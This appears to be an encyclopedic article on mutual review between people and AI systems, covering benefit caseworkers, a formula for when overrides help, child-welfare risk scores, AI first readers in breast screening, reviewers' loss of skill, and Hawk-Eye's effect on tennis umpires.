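# Mutual review of human and AI judgements, with the participation of affected groups

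## What mutual review is and why one-way oversight was found wanting

Mutual review is an arrangement in which people and AI systems review each other's judgements, and the judgements of both are checked against evidence and by the people they affect. In a review, someone or something with the power to question or change a judgement takes a second look at it. Examples include a radiologist rereading a scan that software has marked as clear, software checking an official's arithmetic against the payslips in a file, and a tribunal hearing an appeal. Breast-screening programmes, sports bodies, public agencies and social media companies have adopted or tried some part of the arrangement.

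Mutual review has no single founding text, and the name covers several related arrangements with different origins. Engineers who studied pilots and autopilots wanted a person on hand who could prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person's job was to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning it was to supply responses from which the system could learn. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces how the phrase "human in the loop" came to cover all three roles. Mutual review also takes appeals from administrative law, second readers from medicine, and organised criticism by colleagues from scientific peer review. Terms in this area are still used loosely. For example, Xie and Cullen (2025) write in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that oversight functions "in both directions", by which they mean that people's choices shape what AI systems learn. They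 are not referring to AI systems checking people.

### One benefit application, four checks

In an invented example, a woman who cleans offices part-time applies for help with living costs and uploads two payslips, a tenancy agreement and a letter from her childminder. An AI system compares her form with past applications and official registers and gives it a high risk score, meaning the form resembles claims that turned out to be invalid.

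A caseworker checks the score. He sees that the address register still lists a partner who moved out in the spring, concludes from the tenancy agreement that the claimant now lives alone with her child, and sets the score aside. While approving the claim, he types her monthly wage as 1,450 instead of 1,045.

Before any money goes out, a different AI system checks the caseworker's entries against the payslips. It flags the mismatch, and he corrects the figure.

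Months later, auditors check both the score and the caseworkers' judgements. They draw a random sample of paid claims, interview the households again and work out what each should have received. Across the sample, they find that the score runs too high for people whose households have recently changed, and that caseworkers often forget to count childcare costs.

The claimant can challenge the decision without waiting for the auditors. Her award letter leaves out the childminder, an omission neither the caseworker nor the AI system had noticed, so she asks for reasons and for the decision to be reconsidered. A local advice centre hears from thirty people who had to send in the same documents three times, some of whom gave up. Auditors have no award to recalculate when an application is abandoned, so this problem comes to light because claimants tell each other what happened.

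*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a similar AI check on caseworkers in the United States' Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food benefit. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6 per cent of benefits must pay part of the benefit bill themselves. A large language model reads the case file after the caseworker's preliminary decision and flags possible discrepancies for an experienced colleague. In the simulation, combining these flags with statistical risk scores brought 26 of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 per cent below that level. Using risk scores alone brought 25 below it, at about seven times the reviewing cost in the median jurisdiction. These results depend on assumed detection and correction rates, and it is not yet known whether a model can reliably find such errors in real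 case files.

### The five parts of a review

Every review has a trigger, a body of information that the reviewer sees, a standard, some power over the result, and a record. In the invented benefit office they look like this:

| Check | Trigger | Information seen | Standard applied | Power to change the result | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker checks AI score | Every application | Score, form, documents | Benefit rules, with room for judgement | Can set the score aside | Reason for departing from the score |
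| AI system checks caseworker | Every decision, before payment | Documents and the caseworker's entries | Written policy and arithmetic | Can flag only | The flag and the caseworker's response |
| Outcomes check both | Random sample, months later | File plus a new interview | The correct award | Can prompt retraining or new guidance | Error rates for the score and for caseworkers |
| Claimants check both | A challenge, or a shared complaint | Letter, reasons, their own circumstances | The rules, and fair treatment | Can obtain a fresh decision; as a group, can press for changes | Appeals, complaints and results |

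What triggers a review determines which mistakes reviewers can find. In the combined design that Chohlas-Wood simulated, reviewers of a flagged case check only the flag, so any error the model missed in the same file goes undetected. Timing also matters. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from later inspection of logs and from oversight in advance, where people limit what a system may do before it runs.

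The same study distinguishes between judgements an overseer forms independently of the system and judgements based partly on what the system displays. This distinction is very important for mutual review. The invented caseworker saw the risk score before he opened the payslips, so if he had agreed with it, his agreement would have been weak evidence that the score was right.

Reviewers also need standards for assessing a judgement. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) suggests three questions for referees' reports on scientific papers: whether evidence supports the claim, whether the judgement interprets the matter correctly, and whether the problem justifies the weight placed on it. Reviewers of the benefit office's decision can similarly ask whether the register lists a partner at the address, whether that entry means that he lives there,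 and, if he might, whether that is enough to withhold payment.

Many reviews are ineffective because the reviewer has no power to change anything. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require that an overseer have "causal power", a real ability to change the system or its effects, and warn against "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does nothing. When Britain's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

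Four kinds of power need separate names:

- Advising means offering a view before someone decides, as the risk score does.
- Flagging means signalling that a judgement may be wrong while leaving it in place.
- Overriding means replacing the judgement.
- Arbitrating means making a further decision that settles the case, usually because earlier judgements disagreed.

The formal label can mislead. In the SNAP design, even the experienced colleague does not override the original caseworker. She either dismisses the flag or returns the case to the caseworker for correction. Conversely, an operator may treat a system's advice as an order because they fear the consequences of contradicting it if it later proves right, a fear the EDPS describes.

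The record of a review lets a later reviewer tell whether it was real. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes logs of every override and a documented way to settle disagreements between a person and a high-confidence system. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits of how officials respond to AI recommendations, which could identify officials who approve them too quickly to have read them.

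### Two kinds of error

A checker that looks for something can fail by missing it or by raising a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the checker catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 benefit claims are invalid. The AI score marks 80 of those 100, a sensitivity of 80 per cent, and leaves 810 of the 900 valid claims unmarked, a specificity of 90 per cent. Even at these rates, it marks more valid claims (90) than invalid ones (80). If just 20 claims in 1,000 were invalid, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 16 correct marks and 98 false ones. The two kinds of error also affect different people. The public purse pays for missed invalid claims, while eligible claimants who are wrongly marked face delay, suspicion or refusal.

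The share of flags that are correct is a separate quantity from sensitivity and specificity, and reports of AI performance often make them easy to confuse. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the model flags 80 per cent of the errors it can detect, which is a sensitivity. He also assumes that 80 per cent of flags point to real errors, a share that would change if errors became rarer. A human reviewer then corrects 80 per cent of the real errors put before her. Multiplying the model's detection rate by the reviewer's correction rate shows that 64 per cent of detectable errors get fixed, even if staff have time for every flag.

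All such figures depend on a ground truth, the answer treated as correct when someone scores the judgements. For SNAP, it comes from state auditors who re-examine files, interview participants again and gather new information. They count a payment as wrong only if it differed from the correct amount by more than a set tolerance, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year. This standard is relatively good, but people still produce it, and the sample contains only households that receive benefits, so it never includes wrongful refusals. Elsewhere, ground truth is less reliable. Wang and colleagues class the completeness of a scientific paper's reporting as fairly checkable at the time of review, its technical soundness as checkable to a limited degree, and its novelty as having no reliable ground truth when the decision is due.

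Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a flag, without enough checking. A caseworker who refuses a claim because the score is high, although the payslips are in order, makes an error of commission. One who skips the arithmetic because no flag has appeared makes an error of omission. Mutual review can lead to both errors, since it adds a second machine and the absence of a flag from it may reassure the caseworker.

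### Why a person watching a machine came to look insufficient

Laws and guidelines on AI mostly call for a person who supervises the system and can step in, which is a simpler arrangement than mutual review. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires this for high-risk systems. The appeal is that the machine provides consistency and the person can handle unusual cases that the rules don't cover.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that rely on human oversight, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He concluded that, according to most research, people could not reliably perform the oversight the policies assigned to them. Worse, in his view,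 requiring oversight made doubtful systems look safe and shifted the blame for their failures from agency leaders to frontline staff.

His verdict is harsher than some later ones. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a system's mistakes, and call the overall evidence mixed. But they also find it ironic that agencies often buy an AI system because human experts make mistakes, and then appoint those same experts to supervise it.

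The second problem with one-way oversight is that those experts also make mistakes. The official categories of SNAP error include misapplied policy, faulty data entry, bad arithmetic and information that a household reported but the agency ignored. A rule that covers only the machine does nothing about these errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can even add errors, because an overseer may replace a correct output with a wrong one.

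AI checks on human judgements help only if people and machines tend to miss different things. There is some evidence that they do from AAAI-26, a large AI conference that tried AI-written reviews of submitted papers alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 46.6 per cent of responding committee members agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4 per cent agreed that it overlooked points a human would likely have caught. These are respondents' impressions, not an independent count of errors. An AI check may also change how people decide in the first place, for better or worse.

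Even if a caseworker and a machine reviewed each other's judgements perfectly, the process would still leave out the claimant. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) works through a hypothetical failure of Avola, a Dutch tool that supports decisions on benefits and leaves the final say to a caseworker. An official register is out of date, the caseworker does not notice, and someone loses a benefit they are entitled to. The study lists the inability to contest a decision as a separate loss from the denial itself. The claimant may well be the only person who knows the register is wrong. Claimants can also be harmed in ways that do not appear as payment errors. Chohlas-Wood warns that false flags could slow approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents, but his simulation measures neither.

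Wang and colleagues offer one of the more explicit designs for checking in both directions, "dual-track human–AI mutual supervision". On one track, an AI system criticises a paper without scoring it, and people record where they agree, where they disagree and what it left out. On the other, people write the criticism, and an AI system assigns the rating that best fits their words and checks whether the evidence supports the criticism. The tracks do not share intermediate work, and a chair settles the outcome. The design also includes the principle that judgements should stay open to challenge and reversal. The trial covered one borderline submission, with four recruited supervisors and one chair. All four supervisors found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and the chair found the final decision neither clearly harder nor clearly easier. The trial shows that the design can be carried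 out, but one submission is not enough to show whether it yields better decisions.

There is a serious case against adding more checks. When Gaube and colleagues mapped the oversight of a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Green objects that a nominal human check can make a bad system look respectable, and four such checks might make it look more so. He would require an agency to justify the system in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. EDPS likewise holds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should be fixed before it goes into production. Mutual review can meet this objection only if its findings can stop a system as well as correct single cases. The EDPS checklist gives operators the authority to halt the whole system, but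 gives affected people only an appeal and a channel for feedback.

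## People checking AI outputs

A person who reviews an AI system's output may miss an error, misjudge how much it matters, or correct it without telling anyone who could stop it from happening again. Gaube and colleagues describe the work as a loop and illustrate it with software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. For a radiologist who uses the software, the loop might run as follows:

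1. She monitors the output by comparing the regions that the software has highlighted with what she sees in the scan, and notices that it has missed a bleed.
2. She assesses the risk. A missed bleed delays treatment, so this error endangers the patient.
3. She decides to override the software.
4. She intervenes by changing the report.
5. She reports the error upward, to people who watch the system across many patients.

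The last step matters because some faults do not show in a single case. A clinical safety officer who receives several such reports may find a pattern, and the hospital can then restrict the software to certain patients, suspend it or raise the problem with the vendor.

Gaube and colleagues illustrate the same division of labour with an invented hiring system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit. Poor audio leads to bad transcripts, especially for non-native English speakers, and these can lower the scores. A hiring manager who sees a garbled transcript can ignore the score and judge the applicant herself. But only a technician who compares groups of applicants can discover that scores tend to be low for non-native speakers in general, and switch the scoring off. The manager also needs the tool to warn her about transcription errors and poor audio, because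 she can't tell from a score alone that it is based on a bad transcript.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and propose that an effective overseer must have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The hiring manager is a useful case for testing each of these conditions.

An overseer has causal power over a single case if she can disregard the system's score and invite the person anyway. If the system rejected everyone below a cut-off before she saw the list, she would have no power over those rejections, whatever her job title. The power an overseer needs varies with the setting. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone overseeing a factory robot might need a stop button, whereas someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications might only need to be able to disregard its output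 and report problems to the provider.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that would reduce it. The manager gets that knowledge from a warning that the transcript is unreliable, but not from a bare score of 41 per cent. She also needs time to use it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

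Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep or boredom can take it away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The hiring manager faces a similar problem at her two-hundredth interview if every score so far has looked sensible.

Finally, she has to want to reduce the risk. Her employer may have asked her both to prevent unfairness and to invite only the best candidates, and these duties conflict if preventing unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Having to justify every override in a report may also discourage her.

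On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and one who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer. So a manager who lacked the power or the knowledge to prevent a wrongful rejection was not morally responsible for it, even if her employer named her the overseer and blamed her afterwards.

### When overriding helps

Even a capable and well-meaning reviewer sometimes overrides correct outputs. Whether her reviews help overall depends on how often she does this, and for yes-or-no decisions it is simple to calculate whether they do.

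Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them, reversing a share d of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong output always makes it right, and reversing a right output always makes it wrong. Accuracy therefore rises by e·d and falls by (1 − e)·f:

change in accuracy = e·d − (1 − e)·f

Suppose the system errs in 5 per cent of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but spoils 3 per cent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 25 of the 50 errors and spoils, on average, 28.5 of the 950 correct outputs. Her review therefore lowers accuracy slightly, from 95 per cent to 94.65 per cent.

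Review improves accuracy only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. Put another way, more than half of the reviewer's overrides have to be right. The requirement becomes steeper as the system improves:

| System's error rate (e) | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to reverse a wrong output than a right one | Highest tolerable f if she corrects half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
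| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |

The table's assumption that reviewers still catch half of the errors is optimistic for better systems, whose remaining mistakes may all be hard to spot. Green adds that judging the quality of an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction oneself.

If a reviewer always replaces the system's answer with her own, the final answers are as accurate as hers. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, reports that human experts answer about 65 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading model of 2026 answers about 94 per cent correctly. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, but taken at face value, it means that experts who replaced every answer would lower accuracy by about 29 percentage points. A reviewer who is less accurate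 than the system can still help, but only if she limits her overrides to cases where she has a particular reason to think the system is wrong.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people who saw the predictions of a 90 per cent accurate model were right only 76 per cent of the time, a loss of 14 percentage points. By the formula, they overturned roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the model's correct predictions, depending on how many of its errors they corrected. Participants with a much weaker model reached 57 per cent, which was not a significant improvement on that model alone. Telling participants about the models' accuracy and confidence was not enough to make them more accurate than the model alone.

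Accuracy counts every error equally, which is often wrong. If correcting an error does ten times as much good as spoiling a correct output does harm, the reviewer in the worked example needs a ratio of only 1.9 for her review to be worthwhile, and hers is almost 17. A hospital might reasonably keep a reviewer who lowers accuracy a little but catches dangerous mistakes.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

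Sending people only the outputs in which the system has low confidence can make review more productive, since more of those should be wrong. This works only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones in these cases.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people had trouble telling when the AI was wrong. On 122 low-confidence items, they adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the items it had answered correctly, but brought no significant gain on the others. When people rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 28.9 per cent of the time. If a question has more than two possible answers, people can notice an error without correcting it, so d has to count only the errors they correct.

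*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

The information reviewers see affects their accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts on examples where a model had low confidence. Showing the evidence the model had found, without its verdict, worked best. When the model's verdict was correct, this raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy did not fall (64.0 per cent against a baseline of 61.5). The forms of help that raised accuracy most when the model was right also lowered it most when the model was wrong, and brought no overall gain. Another option is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Green lists this among the more promising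 ideas, although Sterz and colleagues note that people accept such systems less readily.

### Green's critique and the Allegheny screeners

Green argues against oversight mandates on the evidence that people both defer to algorithms and override them when they shouldn't. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the recommendations of risk-assessment tools, typically to detain people recommended for release. Several studies he cites found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also doubts the usual remedies, because explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations and automation bias persists after training.

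Green also thinks the mandates have confused aims. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it is pointless if it isn't allowed to change any.

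The best-known evidence on the other side, which Green acknowledges, comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible neglect or abuse, which sends it to a social worker to investigate. From August 2016 a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers had unknowingly been seeing wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

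Workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. After it arrived, the share of cases they screened in stayed at about 45 per cent overall, but rose from 58 to 71 per cent among cases that deserved the mandatory label. They screened in 66 per cent of all the cases that the tool showed as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those that carried the label by mistake.

That nine-point difference is modest, and more than half of the wrongly labelled families still faced an investigation. The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, against about 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they investigated in this range, compared with 15 per cent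 of the others.

The study does not establish how often the workers were right overall. Its benchmark is the corrected score, which is itself a prediction and covers only some of what a worker should consider. Follow-up exists only for families that someone investigated. The study does show that experienced staff can notice when a score doesn't fit the case.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this partly to the workers' access to the call and to the county's records, which still held the correct information when the tool's inputs were wrong. Much of Green's evidence concerns a different task, in which people second-guess a forecast without knowing anything important that the algorithm missed. Human reviewers are more likely to catch a bad input that they can look up than a bad forecast that nobody can check until later. An agency could use this distinction in the justification that Green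 would require before it adopts an algorithm.

Reviewers also differ from one another. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges frequently override algorithms' recommendations, and that in one study a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. Those judges were less likely than others to release defendants facing violent charges involving an adult. Averages for d and f can therefore hide differences between reviewers whose overrides help and those whose overrides do harm.

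### The Strasbourg breast-screening study

In European breast screening, two radiologists commonly read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested replacing the first radiologist with an AI system. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, a far higher proportion than in ordinary screening. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each did first readings, drawing boxes around anything suspicious. The researchers set the AI's threshold to catch about as many cancers as the radiologists did.

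Four other radiologists then acted as second readers. Each read all 220 cases once, with the first reader's boxes on the screen, and could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones. For each case, the researchers randomised whether the boxes came from the AI system or a radiologist and, separately, whether the second reader knew which. The second reader's decision was final, without the arbitration that screening programmes normally use when readers disagree. The study produced 1,760 double readings, counting each breast separately.

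| First reader | Stage | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | First reading alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| AI system | After second reader | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | First reading alone | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist | After second reader | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

Second readers raised accuracy by almost seven points when the AI system had read first and by half a point when a colleague had. Final accuracy was still 4.2 points lower after an AI first reading, because the AI system had been so much less accurate to begin with. Most of its errors were false alarms, and second readers removed many of them. They were less successful at finding the cancers it had missed, and final sensitivity was 5.5 points lower than after a human first reading. Reweighted to a realistic cancer rate of 0.6 per cent, the results imply that 208 women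 in every 1,000 would be recalled for further tests after an AI first reading, compared with 168 after a human one.

The study's abstract presents 85.2, 79.5 and 80.8 per cent as the AI system's own performance, but the results section gives them as final figures after a second reading. The figures here follow the results section and its tables.

Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or equally wrong, to separate the second readers' behaviour from the AI system's weaknesses. In this comparison, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the first reading came from the AI system (the abstract has 2.05), mainly because radiologists were more willing to dismiss its false alarms than those of a colleague. Second readers also corrected a first reader's error in 19.1 per cent of readings when they knew who or what had made it, and in 13.6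 per cent when they did not. These percentages appear to be shares of all readings, since second readers corrected nearly half of the errors in the pooled results.

In 13 readings, this scepticism led a second reader to dismiss a real cancer that the AI system had marked, usually a small mass or a subtle asymmetry. In another 32, both readers missed the cancer. Second readers correctly rejected 63 per cent of the AI system's boxes around harmless large calcifications, but only 21 per cent of those around benign masses.

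The override formula can be applied to the pooled results, which combine AI and human first readings. Second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors, so d is 48 per cent. They also changed 68 of 1,314 correct readings to incorrect ones, so f is about 5 per cent. First readers were wrong 25 per cent of the time, and review raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. If first readers had been wrong only 5 per cent of the time, review with the same d and f would have lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The calculation is rough because the pooled table implies a first-reading accuracy of 74.7 per cent, whereas an even mix of the AI system and the radiologists should give about 79 per cent.

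The randomised design makes the comparison between AI-first and human-first reading fairly convincing for these readers and this threshold. But the study used a single centre, readers had no earlier mammograms to compare, and the large number of cancers may have made them more vigilant than usual. They also received a summary of the AI system's common failures beforehand. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the system.

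### Loss of skill

Checking an AI system's work takes much the same expertise as doing the work, and people keep that expertise by practising. The World Economic Forum article argues that oversight therefore weakens as systems take over more tasks. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and drafts none herself. She may gradually become less able to notice when a necessary clause is missing.

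The argument is plausible, but the article does not measure any loss of skill. Gaube and colleagues share the concern and cite a case study of skill erosion under automation, as well as an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of endoscopists in several centres who had used AI during colonoscopies. Observational studies can link AI use with weaker unaided performance, but they cannot easily rule out the effects of other changes in staff, patients or workload over the same period. There is good reason to take the risk seriously, but much less basis for saying how fast skill declines or in which jobs.

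A fairly small decline in skill could lead a reviewer to reduce accuracy rather than improve it. If a system errs 5 per cent of the time, a reviewer who corrects 50 per cent of its errors and spoils 2 per cent of its correct outputs raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. If lack of practice reduces her correction rate to 35 per cent, she lowers accuracy by 0.15 points. She is unlikely to notice the change, because it consists of errors she no longer sees.

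The World Economic Forum article proposes that reviewers regularly work without the AI system, as pilots regularly fly without autopilot, and that rules require them to demonstrate that they can override it competently. Sterz and colleagues recommend training that shows people the system's errors so that they recognise similar ones later. Unaided practice takes up some of the time the system was meant to save, so a busy office could easily cut it.

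Staff who have never worked without the system have no earlier skill to maintain. The Allegheny screeners had learned to read case records before the risk score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this might explain why they could resist the score when it was wrong. The researchers could not tell from their data whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

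## AI systems checking human decisions

In the reverse arrangement, a person decides first and an AI system looks for mistakes. The check usually has four steps:

1. A person makes a decision and records it.
2. The system either works out its own answer to the same question or predicts how likely the person is to be wrong.
3. It compares its answer with the person's, or the predicted risk of error with a threshold.
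4. It stays silent, flags the decision, blocks it or overrides it.

When a machine is clearly better than people at a question, it can check their decisions by working out its own answer and comparing it with theirs. In professional tennis, the Hawk-Eye camera system calculates where the ball landed, and if the umpire's call differs, the umpire was almost certainly wrong. When the machine and people are about equally good, it is more useful for the machine to predict where people will make mistakes. A system that is no better than caseworkers on average may still learn that they often forget childcare costs, and flag only those cases.

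### Silence, flags, blocks and overrides

Blocking a decision means stopping it from taking effect until the person who made it changes it or someone else approves it. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites research at Zalando, an online fashion retailer whose category managers can suggest discounts based on what they know about trends. The managers' poor interventions cancelled out the benefits of their good ones, and an algorithm that predicted and blocked the poor ones could have recovered the gains.

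How much power a system should have depends on how often it objects to correct decisions, and on how well people can tell its good objections from its bad ones. The formula for human overrides also works with the roles reversed, so that e is the share of a person's decisions that are wrong. The system objects to a share s of the wrong decisions and a share u of the right ones, and the person gives way to a share a of the justified objections and a share b of the mistaken ones:

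change in accuracy = e·s·a − (1 − e)·u·b

When the system overrides the person, the person has no choice, so a and b are both 1. Suppose an official gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and the system objects to 60 of those 100. If the system only flags decisions, the official accepts 70 per cent of its justified objections and 20 per cent of its mistaken ones.

| Share of correct decisions the system objects to | Change in accuracy if it overrides | Change in accuracy if it flags |
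|---|---|---|
| 8% | −1.2 points | +2.8 points |
| 0.5% | +5.6 points | +4.1 points |

At the higher rate of false objections, letting the AI system override the official corrects 60 decisions but makes 72 wrong. Flagging the decision for the official to review helps, because the official rejects most of the mistaken objections. At the lower rate, the override is better, because the main effect of the official's review is to reject justified objections.

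Blocking delays correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and an official with a queue of claimants may give way simply to clear the block. The formula also holds e fixed, although people may decide differently when a machine is checking them, as tennis umpires did.

### Learning when to advise

A system can also reduce its false objections by learning when to withhold advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with people who estimated how likely defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. A risk tool made its own estimate. People usually see such a tool's estimate every time, but Noti and Chen trained a second model, the advising policy, to decide when to show it.

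The researchers trained the policy on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. They labelled an example "advise" if the tool's estimate had been closer than the person's to what the defendant went on to do, which was the case for a third of the predictions, and "do not advise" otherwise. In use, the policy takes in the case description, the tool's estimate and the person's first estimate. It reveals the tool's estimate only if it predicts that the tool is closer, and the person can then revise their own.

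In the experiment, 1,096 online participants each judged 50 defendants. Noti and Chen recorded an outcome as 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. Their linear score is 1 minus the distance between estimate and outcome. Their quadratic score is 1 minus the square of that distance, so one large error lowers the score more than several small errors adding up to the same distance.

| When participants saw the tool's estimate | Linear score | Quadratic score | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
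|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.578 | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.622 | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when the tool really was closer | 0.653 | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Participants with the learned policy did better on both scores than those who always saw the estimate, but worse than the tool alone (0.801) on the quadratic score. The last row is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because it uses the outcomes to choose when to advise.

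Under the policy, participants wrongly classed far fewer defendants as likely to break the terms, but they missed more than half of those who did. A court might welcome this trade if it cared more about avoiding needless detention than about catching violations. Noti and Chen had trained the policy to advise whenever the tool's estimate was closer than the participant's, giving both kinds of error equal weight.

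Participants accepted 73.5 per cent of the advice when a learned policy chose which cases to show it on, compared with 30.5 per cent when they saw advice on every case. Another group saw advice on randomly chosen cases and accepted 68.3 per cent of it, so better timing explains only part of the difference. People may pay more attention to advice when they receive it less often, which would be useful if the advice were mostly right but dangerous if it were not.

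### Tennis umpires after 2006

Top-level tennis began using Hawk-Eye to check umpires' calls in March 2006. The system tracks the ball with six to ten cameras and predicts where it lands, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. Players could challenge two or three calls a set, and a successful challenge did not count against the limit. After each challenge, a large screen showed the ball's path to the umpire, the players and the crowd, and Hawk-Eye's result replaced the umpire's call if the two differed.

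Hawk-Eye recorded matches for television before players could use it to challenge calls, so Almog and colleagues could compare umpires' decisions before and after review was introduced. They linked its record of every bounce to a record of players' challenges, and checked the links by watching 43 matches on video. Their data cover 698 men's singles matches, 109 from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it. Before review, umpires were wrong on 0.61 per cent of all bounces, but on 13.9 per cent of those within 100 millimetres of a line and 32.9 per cent of those within 20 millimetres.

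After review began, mistakes on balls within 100 millimetres fell by 8 per cent, or 1.1 percentage points, but the fall was not statistically significant. The estimate adjusts for the ball's distance and speed and the stage of the match.

The evidence is much stronger that umpires started making different mistakes. Their error rate rose by 8.5 percentage points (34 per cent) on balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and fell by about 4 points on balls up to 20 millimetres inside it. Umpires had begun to call the closest balls in more often, 49 per cent of the time, up from 42.8 per cent.

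The rules made this a sensible response. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and the player challenges, the player wins the point. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, the rally has already stopped, so the umpire must decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball and then either order a replay or award the point, which often infuriates one player.

Of the closest balls, 51.6 per cent were in, but before review umpires called a smaller share in. The shift therefore brought the proportion of "in" calls closer to the truth, but did not make individual calls more accurate. Weighted by how often balls fell on each side of the line, the two estimates imply that the error rate for balls within 20 millimetres of it rose by about two percentage points overall.

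To estimate the size of the umpires' new aversion, Almog and colleagues modelled an umpire who weighs the effort of concentrating against the penalty for being wrong. They used matches without review to estimate that effort, then calculated what penalty for being overruled would explain the calls umpires made once review existed. In the model, umpires weighed a wrong "out" call 37 per cent more heavily under review, while the weight they gave a wrong "in" call did not change significantly. The 37 per cent figure depends on the model's assumption that umpires trade off attention and embarrassment in a consistent way.

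The shift took more than a year to emerge fully, so a short pilot could have missed it. It was clear only in the early rounds of tournaments, where umpires tend to be less skilled.

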